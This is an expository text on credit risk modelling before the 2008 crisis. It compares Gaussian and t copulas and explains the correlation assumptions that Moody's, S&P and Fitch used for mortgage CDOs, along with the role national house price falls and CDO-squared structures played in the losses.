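Defaults can still be correlated under the Gaussian copula even though its tail dependence is zero. Tail dependence describes the limit as defaults become infinitely rare, and loans default at ordinary rates. The next table gives the chance that one loan defaults given that another has, at a latent correlation of 0.30.

| Default probability of each loan | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, four degrees of freedom |
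| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 23.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 5.6% | 19.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 16.2% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the probability of joint default falls toward zero as defaults become rarer, but more slowly than under independence. At a default probability of 0.1 percent, joint default is 15 times as likely as under independence. The critics are right that the t copula gives a much higher probability still, and the gap between the two copulas widens as defaults become rarer. At a default probability of 5 percent, the t copula makes joint default less than twice as likely as the Gaussian copula does.

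Investors in a senior tranche care about the whole pool. For a very large pool with a default probability of 5 percent, the two copulas compare as follows.

| Copula and latent correlation | Default correlation | Chance that more than 30% default | Chance that more than half default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, 0.04 | 0.009 | about one in 130 million | practically zero |
| Gaussian, 0.30 | 0.098 | 1.4% | 0.13% |
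| t (four degrees of freedom), 0.05 | 0.098 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| t (four degrees of freedom), 0.30 | 0.197 | 3.6% | 0.9% |

With a Gaussian copula, raising the latent correlation from 0.04 to 0.30 increases the chance of losing more than 30 percent of the loans from negligible to 1.4 percent. Switching to the t copula at 0.30 then multiplies that chance by about two and a half. Switching to the t copula while keeping the correlation near 0.04 adds almost as much risk as raising the correlation alone. Among these cases, the model makes mass default negligible only when it combines a Gaussian copula with a low correlation.

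The two middle rows have the same default correlation and similar chances of losing more than 30 percent. Defaults on more than half the pool are about four times as likely under the Gaussian copula as under the t copula, although the Gaussian copula's tail dependence is zero. This happens because a tiny divisor in the t copula makes all the hidden variables extreme, some positive and some negative. When the latent correlation is low, each loan then has roughly an even chance of default. In the Gaussian model, a very bad factor pushes all the loans toward default.

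Frey and McNeil found something similar when they held default correlation fixed. In the riskier pool, the 99th percentile was 2,214 defaults under the Gaussian copula and 2,181 under a t copula. But their t copula had 20 degrees of freedom, which makes it close to Gaussian. With fewer degrees of freedom, a t copula sometimes can't produce a default correlation as weak as the one they were matching. In *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models*, Hamerle and Rösch conclude that fitting the wrong copula may bias the estimated parameters and still forecast losses adequately. This is presumably because an error in the parameters can partly offset the error in the copula's shape.

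The rarer default is, the more the choice of copula matters relative to the correlation. By Vasicek's formula, raising the latent correlation to 0.30 in Frey and McNeil's riskier pool, while keeping the Gaussian copula, would lift the 99th percentile to about 4,200 defaults, more than the t copula did. In the safer pool, the same change would lift the percentile only to about 600, well short of the t copula's 1,074. The choice of correlation was probably the larger issue for subprime loans, which default often, but the choice of copula mattered more for a pool of bonds that supposedly almost never default.

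### What traders saw in prices

Until 2003, nobody could easily check the Gaussian copula against market prices. Investment banks then created standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 investment-grade firms in North America. Traders could now run the model backwards from a tranche's price to find the correlation that would produce it, which they called the implied correlation.

If the model had been right, every tranche would have implied the same correlation, since they all covered the same list of companies. Instead, the most senior tranche always implied a higher correlation than the middle ones, a pattern traders called the correlation skew. For some middle tranches, two different correlations fitted the price, and for others none did. J.P. Morgan's modelers avoided this problem by calculating correlations for overlapping slices that all began at the first dollar of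 loss, a method called base correlation. The model could then match market prices exactly, but only by using a different correlation for each slice of the same pool.

The skew is good evidence that a single-correlation Gaussian copula did not describe prices. It is weaker evidence about defaults, since prices also include what buyers demand for the work involved. In *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), one modeler suggested that the fair return on the safest tranche might be 0.03 percent a year under the model, but that nobody would do the legal and accounting work for less than about 0.10 percent. The prices also came from corporate debt, not mortgages.

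In May 2005 a change in the correlation parameter caused losses. Banks had sold clients investments that mimicked the middle tranches of corporate CDOs, which left the banks holding more insurance on those tranches than they wanted. They sold the excess to hedge funds, which paid for it and earned a larger income by insuring the lowest tranches against default. The funds sized the two positions so that gains on one would offset losses on the other if credit risk generally rose or fell. But the model calculated those sizes for a given correlation, and the funds would lose money if the implied correlation fell.

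On May 5, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Investors saw trouble at particular companies rather than in the whole economy. The cost of insuring the lowest tranches jumped while the cost of insuring the middle ones fell, and the funds lost money on both sides of their trade. Neither carmaker defaulted that year, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the copula predicted defaults. It did expose a risk that the standard hedge left out by assuming constant correlation.

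Many of the people using the model already distrusted it. Of the eight modelers whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the credit crisis, five gave a view of the Gaussian copula. Four of them criticized it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, the most junior, came closest to defending it but admitted that it lacked "fat tails", meaning that it underestimated how often extreme events happen.

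Banks kept using the Gaussian copula largely because other banks did. Traders wanted to count the expected profit on a ten-year deal in the year they signed it, since their bonuses depended on that year's profit. Accountants and auditors were more willing to allow this if the valuation came from the market's standard model. A trader with a better model would also have had to hedge at prices that other banks were still setting with the Gaussian copula, and could have lost money for years even though the better model was right. J.P. Morgan adopted base correlation for its valuations only a year after promoting it, because by then the rest of the market had adopted it.

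After the credit crisis began in 2007, even base correlation started to fail. Investors were so worried about a general collapse that insurance on the most senior corporate tranches cost more than the model could produce at any correlation, including 100 percent. This was partly due to an assumption separate from the copula, that lenders would always recover 40 percent of a defaulted debt. Under that standard assumption, the pool could lose no more than 60 percent even if every company in it defaulted. Modelers responded by letting recoveries fall when the economy was bad, which made the model fit prices again, and most banks kept the Gaussian copula.

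## What the rating agencies assumed about joint default

The rating agencies' models underestimated default correlation (Bouveret, Fennell and Horri, 2020). This description is more accurate than the common claim that the agencies treated mortgage defaults as independent, or nearly so, which is only partly right. When the agencies rated pools of loans, they did treat defaults as independent, but only after raising the default rate to a level they associated with a severe slump. For mortgage CDOs, they assumed a fairly strong correlation between two subprime bonds (bonds backed by subprime loans) and almost none between a subprime bond and a prime one.

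The agencies made different assumptions about loans and bonds because separate groups of analysts handled the two stages of rating a mortgage CDO. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reconstructs the process from 87 interviews and the agencies' technical papers. One group rated the mortgage-backed securities. A second group, which specialized in CDOs, took those ratings as given and estimated how the rated bonds would default together. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch all divided the work this way so that they did not have to analyze the underlying loans again.

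### Pools of loans

The analysts who rated pools of loans had almost no explicit model of correlation. Those at S&P instead used a stress scenario, and a tranche could be rated AAA only if it would survive default rates like those of the Great Depression. In MacKenzie's illustration, that rate is 10 percent for a benchmark pool of prime loans, but the analysts might raise it to 40 percent for a pool of subprime loans with small down payments and little documentation. For higher ratings they also assumed a larger loss on each defaulted loan, since a depression would lower the price of a foreclosed house.

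This is conditional independence, as in the example of good and bad years. The analysts picked a bad year and tested whether the tranche would survive it, without estimating how often such a year would come. That is a reasonable way to test a senior tranche in a large pool. The method needs no correlation figure, but its reliability depends on the chosen scenario.

If too many of a pool's loans came from one area, the analysts required a larger cushion against losses. National lenders could easily avoid this penalty by mixing loans from many states, and they usually did. The rule protected investors against a regional slump but not a nationwide one.

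### Moody's binomial expansion technique

Until the middle of 2005, Moody's rated mortgage CDOs with the binomial expansion technique, which it had introduced for other CDOs in 1996. An analyst first used the bonds' ratings to find their average default probability, which was about 5 percent for a pool rated BBB. The analyst then replaced the real pool with a smaller, imaginary pool of identical, independent bonds, whose number was called the diversity score. The binomial formula gave the probability of each possible number of defaults, and a separate model of the CDO's payment rules gave the loss to each tranche in each case. The average of those losses, weighted by probability, determined each tranche's rating.

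The ten independent bonds in Witt's example were an imaginary pool of this kind, representing 100 corporate bonds from different industries. Moody's assumed only that the imaginary bonds were independent, and it allowed for correlation among the real bonds by using fewer imaginary ones.

For corporate bonds, Moody's found the diversity score by counting the bonds in each industry, with each extra bond adding less than the last and no industry adding more than five. For pools of mortgage bonds and similar securities, Gluck and Remeza (2000), in *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs*, calculated it from assumed default correlations. If n bonds are the same size and have the same default probability, and every pair has default correlation ρ, the diversity score is

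D = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This choice gives the imaginary pool the same average loss and variance as the real one. As n grows, D approaches its upper limit, 1/ρ.

Witt gave the Commission a table of the default correlations that Moody's used for investment-grade bonds in 2004 and 2005, and warned that it was indicative rather than definitive. Two bonds from the same residential mortgage category had a default correlation of 14 percent. For bonds from different residential categories, the correlation was 10.75 percent for some pairs but only 3 percent for others, including the pairing of better and weaker grades of home loan (roughly, prime and subprime). The correlation between any residential category and commercial mortgages was zero.

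With these figures, an issuer could raise the diversity score a great deal by mixing categories. A hundred bonds of the weaker residential grade have a score of 6.7. Replacing half of them with bonds of the better grade raises the score to 10.7, and replacing half with commercial bonds raises it to 13.6. Suppose a senior claim has a 30 percent cushion, each bond has a 5 percent chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole bond. With the scores rounded to 7, 11 and 14 stand-ins, the claim's chance of losing money is 0.38 percent for the single-grade pool, 0.16 percent for the pool with both residential grades, and 0.04 percent for the pool with commercial bonds. The low correlations between categories therefore mattered at least as much as the higher ones within them.

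Gluck and Remeza tried to allow for some shared causes. They usually treated two tranches of the same deal as a single bond, and they assumed an "extremely high correlation" between two deals that the same issuer sold in the same year. They considered their figures valid only if no more than about 20 percent of the underlying loans came from one state, with a higher limit for California, New York and Texas. These rules accounted for the risk of a careless lender or a regional slump. To account for the national economy, Moody's relied on a stress factor that raised every bond's default probability.

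Fender and Kiff's *CDO rating methodology* (2004) reports that this factor was 1.5 for a tranche seeking Moody's top rating and shrank to 1 for the lowest ratings. A factor of 1.5 would turn a default probability of 5 percent into 7.5 percent. In Vasicek's model with a latent correlation of 0.30, about one draw in five of the common factor produces a default rate above 7.5 percent. Moody's applied its factor on top of the diversity score, so the factor didn't have to account for all the clustering, but it was much milder than S&P's Depression scenario for loans.

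Because the binomial technique matched only the average and variance of a pool's losses, it could misjudge the extreme ones. Fender and Kiff compared it with a simulation of 60 corporate bonds worth $600 million. With fairly high correlations and a $50 million cushion below the senior tranche, the technique put that tranche's expected loss at only a quarter of the simulation's figure. They left out the stress factor, which in most of their cases would have more than made up the difference.

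### Witt's objections and the switch to the copula

The binomial technique became less suitable as CDOs held more mortgages. Moody's-rated CDOs backed by BBB-type bonds had an average diversity score of 17 in 2003 and 14 in 2004, although their pools often held more than a hundred bonds. Witt, who helped run the CDO group at the time, thought the real pools were becoming too different from the few independent bonds the technique used to represent them.

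S&P, Fitch and the investment banks were moving to the Gaussian copula, which Witt calls the normal copula. Witt considered it an improvement for concentrated pools but objected to its thin tails, a problem that was worst for CDOs made from highly rated bonds, which rarely default. Witt also objected that it required simulations, whose results vary with each implementation, so calculation errors were hard to catch.

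Witt worked nights and weekends on an alternative, the correlated binomial, which Moody's published in August 2004. It keeps the imaginary pool of identical bonds but lets their defaults be correlated. Each known default raises the next bond's default probability from p to p + (1 − p)ρ. If p is 5 percent and the correlation ρ is 14 percent, the next bond's chance of default rises to 18 percent after one default, 30 percent after two and 40 percent after three. Witt found that, with matching inputs, his method and the normal copula gave very similar expected losses, while the old technique gave much lower ones for top-rated tranches.

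Moody's chose the copula anyway. It had introduced CDOROM, its copula software, in May 2004, and in June 2005 it adopted new latent correlations for mortgage bonds. The latent correlation was 27 percent for two subprime bonds issued a year apart, 4 percent for a subprime and a prime bond, and 1 percent for a subprime and a commercial mortgage bond. MacKenzie's figures imply about 32 percent for two subprime bonds from the same year.

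In *Moody's Modeling Approach to Rating Structured Finance Cash Flow CDO Transactions*, Xie and Witt (2005) then brought back the correlated binomial as a shortcut, setting its correlation to reproduce CDOROM's results. They also dropped the stress factor, arguing that the new method captured extreme losses much better.

The old table lists default correlations and the new one lists latent correlations, so the old 14 percent and the new 27 percent can't be compared directly. For bonds with a 5 percent chance of default, a default correlation of 14 percent is equivalent to a latent correlation of about 39 percent, which makes the new 27 percent the weaker assumption.

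Moody's had also stopped using independent stand-ins, so this doesn't prove that the new method was more lenient overall. Witt argues that the fair comparison is between the losses each method predicted, and gives figures for a typical pool of BBB-type bonds. With a 19 percent cushion, the two methods gave almost the same expected loss. With a 21 percent cushion, where the old method applied its full stress, the expected loss was 0.0113 percent under the new method and 0.0050 percent under the old one. The new method was therefore stricter about top-rated tranches of these pools. Witt concedes that the copula may have lowered standards for the smaller number of CDOs made from highly rated bonds.

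### S&P and Fitch

S&P released its copula software, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. For corporate debt it used a latent correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry and zero between companies in different industries. S&P still allowed for some dependence between industries by raising default probabilities to account for a bad economy, as it did for loans.

A former insider told MacKenzie that S&P's modelers chose a correlation of 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to an older rule of thumb. Under that rule, which S&P used before it had a copula model, it lowered the rating of all the debt from any industry that made up more than 8 percent of a pool. The modelers then used the same 0.3 for two mortgage bonds of the same type, and 0.1 for asset-backed bonds of different types.

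One document MacKenzie cites suggests that S&P estimated its correlation figures for mortgage bonds from data, but an interviewee recalled that the modelers tried and found the data too limited. S&P's choice of 0.3 for bonds of the same type looked cautious in 2001. A later S&P study found an average correlation of only 0.06 between the losses on pairs of mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002. When S&P chose the figure, subprime bonds made up 30 to 40 percent of a typical CDO's pool, so most pairs of bonds were of different types. By 2004, CDOs with three-quarters or more of their pool in subprime bonds were common, and in those the 0.3 applied to most pairs.

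Fitch released its software, VECTOR, in July 2003. Fitch set the correlations for mortgage bonds by expert judgment and seems to have used 0.55 for two subprime bonds. This was probably less strict than it sounds, because VECTOR simulated one year at a time and ignored how surviving bonds had fared in earlier years. That made large clusters of defaults less common over the life of a deal. The share of CDOs that Fitch rated also fell, from about 65 percent before 2004 to about 15 percent in 2006 and 2007, while Moody's and S&P each rated 85 to 95 percent.

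### How close to independence

The next table shows what each of the agencies' main assumptions implies for two bonds that each have a 5 percent chance of default, expressed as the chance that the second defaults if the first does. It uses the bivariate normal distribution to convert latent correlations into these probabilities.

| Pair of bonds | Published figure | Default correlation | Chance that the second defaults |
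| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bonds | none | 0 | 5% |
| Moody's before June 2005, same residential category | 14% (default) | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Moody's before June 2005, better and weaker residential grades | 3% (default) | 0.03 | 7.9% |
| Moody's from June 2005, two subprime bonds a year apart | 27% (latent) | 0.085 | 13.1% |
| Moody's from June 2005, subprime and prime | 4% (latent) | 0.009 | 5.9% |
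| S&P from 2001, same type | 0.3 (latent) | 0.098 | 14.3% |
| S&P from 2001, different types | 0.1 (latent) | 0.026 | 7.4% |
| Fitch, two subprime bonds | 0.55 (latent) | 0.24 | 27.6% |

Moody's and S&P both assumed that if one subprime bond defaulted, another became at least two and a half times as likely to default. From June 2005, Moody's treated a subprime and a prime bond as nearly independent. It assumed that if one defaulted, the other's chance of default rose by less than a percentage point. Before that date, Moody's assumed no correlation beyond its stress factor for residential and commercial mortgages.

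The low correlations assumed between categories affected even CDOs that held little except mortgage bonds. In a sample pool that Xie and Witt describe as similar to real deals, 40 percent of the bonds were subprime, 30 percent were midprime (a grade in between) and 5 percent were prime. More than half of the pairs of mortgage bonds combined different grades, and the June 2005 table gave those pairs a latent correlation of 4 percent. The average latent correlation across all pairs of bonds in the pool was about 14 percent.

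Fender and Kiff use the same 60 corporate bonds to show how much such links can matter. When they assumed a latent correlation of 0.3 within industries and zero between them, the senior tranche with a $50 million cushion had an expected loss low enough for a AAA rating. Raising the correlation between industries to 0.2 lowered the rating to BBB+.

### Where the numbers came from

Moody's openly admitted that its first correlations were mostly guesswork. Witt calls them "educated guesses", and Gluck and Remeza called them "more or less a theoretical view" because there were no meaningful data on defaults. Gluck and Remeza relied on common sense and long discussions with Moody's specialists in each type of bond.

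The agencies lacked data because these bonds had hardly ever defaulted. A Moody's report from February 2001, which MacKenzie quotes, noted the common belief that no asset-backed security had ever defaulted. Witt adds that the CDO group had no research staff and almost no ability to do meaningful research, although its business was growing by 50 percent a year.

In 2005, Moody's began estimating correlations from rating changes, which are much more common than defaults. American Banker's *Moody's changes correlation assumptions* reports the switch and quotes the agency's admission that a lack of default data had limited its earlier approach. Witt thinks the new figures came from a more systematic study of more data. But the extra observations came from the same few years, which did not include a national fall in house prices.

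The only recession in the agencies' data made the problem worse, because it seemed to show that subprime bonds could withstand a downturn. The share of subprime borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments doubled within six months in 2000 and stayed high for two years. Most investors in subprime bonds still lost nothing, because house prices kept rising. A borrower in trouble could often sell the house, and a lender that foreclosed could recover most of its money. The agencies could therefore see how mortgage bonds behaved when unemployment rose, but not what would happen if house prices fell everywhere.

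### Would higher figures have been justified?

Witt now says the correlations in both the old method and the June 2005 table should have been higher, but that much higher figures would have been hard to justify at the time. People at Moody's almost always accepted only past data as objective evidence. Investors weren't asking for more caution either. The extra interest they demanded on top-rated mortgage CDOs fell from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 by June 2005, and did not rise above 0.4 until March 2007.

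Critics at the time mostly worried about other things, such as S&P's assumption of zero correlation between corporate industries. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw the trouble with using a correlation of 0.3 for mortgage bonds. Mark Adelson, an analyst, warned in 2003 that the agencies understated correlation and that it could rise in a downturn, but his examples of high values ranged from 0.25 to 0.4, which included S&P's 0.3.

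The defense is convincing about what an analyst could have persuaded a committee to accept, but weaker as a justification of the figures. Many investors relied on the ratings, so the prices they paid were poor evidence that the ratings were right. A lack of defaults in good years was also no reason to think that correlation was low in bad ones. Gluck and Remeza had chosen their figures without default data, so the lack of data did not prevent the agency from choosing higher ones. And S&P's loan analysts were already using a scenario from the 1930s because nothing in recent experience was severe enough.

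### Diversification counted twice

The agencies could also have estimated the correlation between mortgage bonds from the underlying loans, without any record of bond defaults. The pool behind each bond was already diversified across several thousand loans, so most of its remaining risk was shared with other pools. The first group of analysts gave credit for this diversification when it rated the bonds. The second group gave credit again for combining bonds from different pools, although those pools contained similar loans from the same states.

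Vasicek's formula shows how large this mistake could be. If a single national factor drives all mortgages, two very large pools of the same kind of loan reach any given level of loss at the same moment, so their BBB tranches fail together, even if the latent correlation between individual loans is only 0.04. Real pools differ by lender and region, so their tranches would not be perfectly correlated, but weak correlation between loans does not imply weak correlation between tranches.

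When the agencies rated CDOs made from other corporate CDOs, they already merged the underlying pools of debt and modeled them as one, so they counted the benefit of diversification only once. One group of analysts handled both layers of those deals, whereas two groups split the layers of a mortgage CDO. MacKenzie's interviewees also thought that fully analyzing every loan under a mortgage CDO would have taken too much computing power.

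MacKenzie argues that if S&P's analysts had applied their own Depression scenario to all those loans at once, most of the BBB bonds would have stopped paying. In that case, a CDO made of such bonds could not have had a large AAA tranche.

In about 2006, CDO specialists at one agency tried a simple version of this analysis out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages and recorded how often the BBB tranches of different pools defaulted together. The correlation between tranches was about 0.8, while the agencies were using about 0.3. For two bonds that each had a 5 percent chance of default, one default would mean the other had about a 50 percent chance of defaulting if the 0.8 was a latent correlation, or about 80 percent if it was a default correlation. The specialists never wrote up the result, because they knew their method was crude and rating mortgage CDOs was not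 their job at the time.

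## How a national fall in house prices defeated diversification

Strong correlation between BBB tranches does little harm while house prices are rising, because hardly any of the tranches default. Prices peaked in most American cities in 2006 or 2007. *House Price Moments in Boom-Bust Cycles* (Sinai 2012) puts the national fall at almost 17 percent by late 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Another index, of only ten large cities, fell 38 percent in the five years after its 2006 peak.

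### From falling prices to defaults

Borrowers who could no longer afford their payments could avoid default by selling the house or refinancing, and both depended on its price.

Suppose a household borrowed $223,000, about the average loan in the New Century pool, to buy a house worth $248,000. The loan is 90 percent of the house's value. If the price rises by 10 percent, a lender willing to lend 90 percent of the new value will offer about $245,000, enough to repay the old loan with some cash left over. If the price falls by 20 percent, the house is worth about $198,000. A sale would leave the household owing about $25,000, and a new loan of 90 percent of the value would fall about $44,000 short of repaying the old one. Few households with poor credit had the cash to cover either shortfall. One bad year for house prices therefore blocked both sale and refinancing for every household in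 the area with a similar loan.

New Century's borrowers took out their loans in the second quarter of 2006, so their payments would first jump two years later, when house prices were already falling. The rate on a 30-year mortgage fell to 5.23 percent in June 2003. It was generally higher than that until government policies pushed it down in late 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010).

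Defaults then pushed prices down further. The studies of neighborhood contagion found that foreclosed homes lowered the value of nearby houses. This left more owners without equity. The mortgage market added a second feedback loop. CDO managers had been buying virtually all of the BBB tranches, and when these began to fail, investors stopped buying CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, report that worldwide CDO sales fell from $551.7 billion in 2006 to $53.1 billion in 2008. Without buyers for the BBB tranches, Wall Street could not package new subprime loans, and lenders that relied on selling their loans stopped making them. A subprime borrower who still had some equity could then fail to refinance simply because nobody was lending.

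Some people foresaw this loop. *The CDO Machine* quotes the market commentator James Grant, who had warned that without CDO buyers, credit would dry up and the housing market would suffer.

### How closely did cities move together?

Although the fall in house prices was national, its size varied widely between cities. Sinai found that prices in most metropolitan areas fell by much less than the national 17 percent, and the most common fall was under 10 percent. But in many areas prices fell by 30, 40 or even 50 percent. The largest swings were on the coasts and in Florida, and larger cities generally fared worse.

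This variety protected diversified pools less than it might have because lenders had not spread subprime loans evenly. The New Century pool was concentrated in California and Florida, and a pool from another lender was likely to have many loans there too. Even a small fall in prices could hurt borrowers who had started with little equity. In the example above, a fall of 10 percent is enough to wipe out the household's stake.

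Cotter, Gabriel and Roll (2012), in *Can Metropolitan Housing Risk be Diversified?*, measured how far US housing markets depended on the same causes. For each of 384 metropolitan areas, they calculated how much of the variation in quarterly price changes could be explained by national factors such as interest rates, unemployment and personal income. They did this for overlapping periods of 20 quarters. The average share explained rose from about 70 percent in 2000 to about 83 percent at the end of the decade. In California it rose from about 75 percent to almost 95 percent in 2008, then fell back to about 75 percent during the bust.

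The percentages of variation explained are less impressive than they look. Cotter and colleagues list at least a dozen national factors, and a dozen series of random numbers would "explain" about 63 percent of the variation in 20 observations by chance. The increase in the percentages is better evidence, since chance should have inflated the earlier and later figures about equally.

Over the full sample, from 1975 to early 2010, the average correlation between two areas' price changes was only 0.20. An investor who saw this would have thought diversification worked well. Cotter and colleagues explain that a low pairwise correlation can coexist with heavy dependence on shared causes, because places can respond to the same causes differently. In their example, Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong both depend on the world economy, but a rise in the oil price helps Saudi Arabia and hurts Hong Kong. Investing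 in both protects against a change in the oil price, but much less against a cause that pushes both places the same way.

The paper also calculates the risk of a housing portfolio split equally among 102 areas. The standard deviation of its quarterly return rose from about 0.5 percentage points at the start of the decade to almost 2.5 in 2008. Part of that increase came from larger swings within each city, which diversification could not have removed. But the share of risk that diversification removed also tended to shrink as national factors grew more important.

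*Can Housing Risk Be Diversified?* (Cotter, Gabriel and Roll, 2015), the published version of the study, links the rising correlation between cities' house prices during the boom to easier lending standards and the rapid growth of private mortgage securities. During the bust, employment and incomes became important. The link with securities is only an association, but a plausible explanation is that once the same investors were financing loans in Phoenix and Miami, both cities depended on those investors' willingness to keep buying. The mortgage securities market, which relied on low correlation between regions, may therefore have helped to raise it, and an analyst using data from the 1990s would have missed the change.

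### Two kinds of AAA bond

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that by September 2008, Moody's had downgraded 36,346 tranches in less than two years, and nearly a third of them had started at its top rating. The average downgrade also grew, from 2.5 steps on the rating scale in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008. Coval and colleagues report on 30 AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 of which fell to junk.

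The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission looked at impairment, a stricter test than a downgrade, which is only a change in an agency's opinion. Moody's counts a bond as impaired if it has missed payments and not made them up, or if its rating has fallen so low that investors should expect heavy losses. Just under 10 percent of the mortgage-backed securities issued in 2006 with Moody's top rating, Aaa, became impaired, compared with over 80 percent of the mortgage CDO bonds issued that year with the same rating.

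The New Century pool shows how this gap could be so large even though both kinds of bond depended on the same housing market. Surplus interest absorbed losses first. Beyond that, losses between 3.10 and 6.55 percent of the pool fell on its BBB bonds, and only losses above 20.65 percent reached its AAA bonds.

Suppose a CDO holds the BBB bonds of 100 pools built in the same way, and its own AAA bonds have a 25 percent cushion. If local slumps cause ten of those pools to lose 10 percent each, while the others lose almost nothing, the CDO loses a tenth of its bonds and its AAA investors are safe. If a national slump causes all 100 pools to lose 10 percent, every BBB bond becomes worthless and the CDO's AAA investors lose everything. Even then, the AAA bonds of the original pools are intact and have more than half of their cushion left.

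Buying BBB bonds from many pools removes the risk that a local slump or one careless lender ruins the whole CDO. It doesn't protect against a national slump that pushes mortgage losses in every pool past 6.55 percent. Because the BBB slices are so thin, a rise of a few percentage points in mortgage losses is enough to take a CDO from no losses to a total loss.

Real mortgage CDOs were only slightly less uniform than this. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70 percent of the pool was in securities backed by home loans, and another 19 percent in tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, so most of the borrowers had bought or refinanced near the peak.

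### Who lost how much

The banks and insurers that had kept or guaranteed the top CDO tranches took the largest losses. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that mortgage CDOs accounted for 42 percent of the write-downs (reductions in the stated value of assets) that financial firms around the world had announced by January 2009.

| Firm | Write-downs on mortgage CDOs, $ billion | All crisis write-downs, $ billion |
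| --- | --- | --- |
| Citigroup | 34.1 | 55.4 |
| AIG | 33.2 | 66.9 |
| Merrill Lynch | 26.1 | 55.1 |
| UBS | 21.9 | 37.8 |
| Ambac | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| All firms | 218.2 | 520.1 |

The firms wrote down $84.8 billion on mortgage-backed securities they held directly, well under half of the CDO figure, even though the market for those securities was far larger.

These figures reflect market values during a panic, and some of the securities later paid more than their prices had implied. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 had traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar and stood at about 5 cents by August 2008. Investors' eventual losses on AAA mortgage-backed securities were surprisingly small. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracks securities issued without a guarantee from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government.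 By 2013 the AAA ones had lost an average of 2.3 percent of their principal.

Subprime AAA securities did even better, losing 0.42 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for AAA securities backed by prime loans, according to a passage from the study quoted in the statistics blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Losses on such securities of all ratings came to less than $350 billion, about 6.5 percent of their pre-crisis value, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

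Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the AAA ratings of mortgage-backed securities were only modestly wrong, and that this challenges the usual view that bad ratings of those securities were a major cause of the crisis. Their average loss of 2.3 percent is compatible with the Commission's finding that nearly 10 percent of one bad year's bonds became impaired, since an impaired bond usually loses only part of its principal and the average includes bonds from better years.

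The 0.42 percent loss is still high for AAA, at more than twice Fitch's ten-year default probability for a AAA corporate bond. The expected loss on such a bond must be even lower than its default probability, because a defaulted bond usually pays something. But a rating is a forecast across good and bad conditions, and this loss occurred in very bad ones, so it is weak evidence that the original forecast was far off. The study's main limitation for judging the whole collapse is that it covers mortgage-backed securities but not the CDOs built from them, where the worst failures occurred.

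### A simulation of pooling twice

Coval and colleagues had reproduced this contrast in a simulation of 40 pools, each containing 100 hypothetical bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and if it defaulted, it would repay half its face value. They divided each pool into a junior tranche that took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche that took the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche that took the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The result is a CDO-squared, a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs. A mortgage CDO has much the same structure, since mortgage-backed securities are already tranches.

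Each tranche was rated by comparing its simulated chance of loss with Fitch's default rates. In the first round, the junior tranche had a 97.52 percent chance of losing money and received no rating. The middle tranche had a 2.07 percent chance and earned a BBB−. The senior tranche, which covered 88 percent of the pool, was practically certain to pay and earned a AAA. In the CDO-squared, which pooled BBB− tranches, both the senior and middle tranches earned AAA, so 94 percent of the pool was now rated AAA.

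Coval and colleagues give the default correlation within each pool as 0.20, but their results imply a much weaker one. The junior tranche loses money if even one of the 100 bonds defaults, so its chance of loss is easy to recalculate with Vasicek's model. That chance would be about 57 percent with a default correlation of 0.20 and 84.7 percent with a latent correlation of 0.20, which would also raise the middle tranche's chance of loss to 9.4 percent. With a latent correlation of 0.04, the model reproduces the published figures of 97.5 percent for the junior tranche and 2.1 percent for the middle one.

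The most likely explanation is that 0.20 was the weight on the common factor, which is √ρ in Vasicek's formula, so the latent correlation was 0.04. The published ratings for higher correlations fit this explanation. At a setting of 0.40, for example, the senior tranche was rated in the A range. A latent correlation of 0.16, which is 0.40 squared, gives the tranche about a 0.8 percent chance of loss, and that matches the rating. A latent correlation of 0.40 would give it about a 4 percent chance, which is speculative grade.

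The baseline was therefore close to independence, with a default correlation of about 0.009. The next table shows how the ratings changed when Coval and colleagues raised either the correlation or the default probability. It converts their settings of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 into latent correlations and leaves out the plus and minus signs on the ratings.

| Change from the baseline | CDO, middle | CDO, senior | CDO-squared, middle | CDO-squared, senior |
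| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Latent correlation 0.16 | BB | A | B | AAA |
| Latent correlation 0.36 | B | BBB | C | AAA |
| Latent correlation 0.64 | B | BB | CC | AA |
| Default probability 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | CCC | A | below the scale | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | CC | BBB | below the scale | B |

Doubling the default probability to 10 percent reduced the expected payment on the first-round senior tranche by only 0.01 percent, although its rating fell. The same change halved the expected payment on the middle tranche of the CDO-squared, which had also started at AAA. Coval and colleagues thought first-round senior tranches were unlikely to lose much except in an economic catastrophe, and the later figures for AAA mortgage-backed securities are consistent with that.

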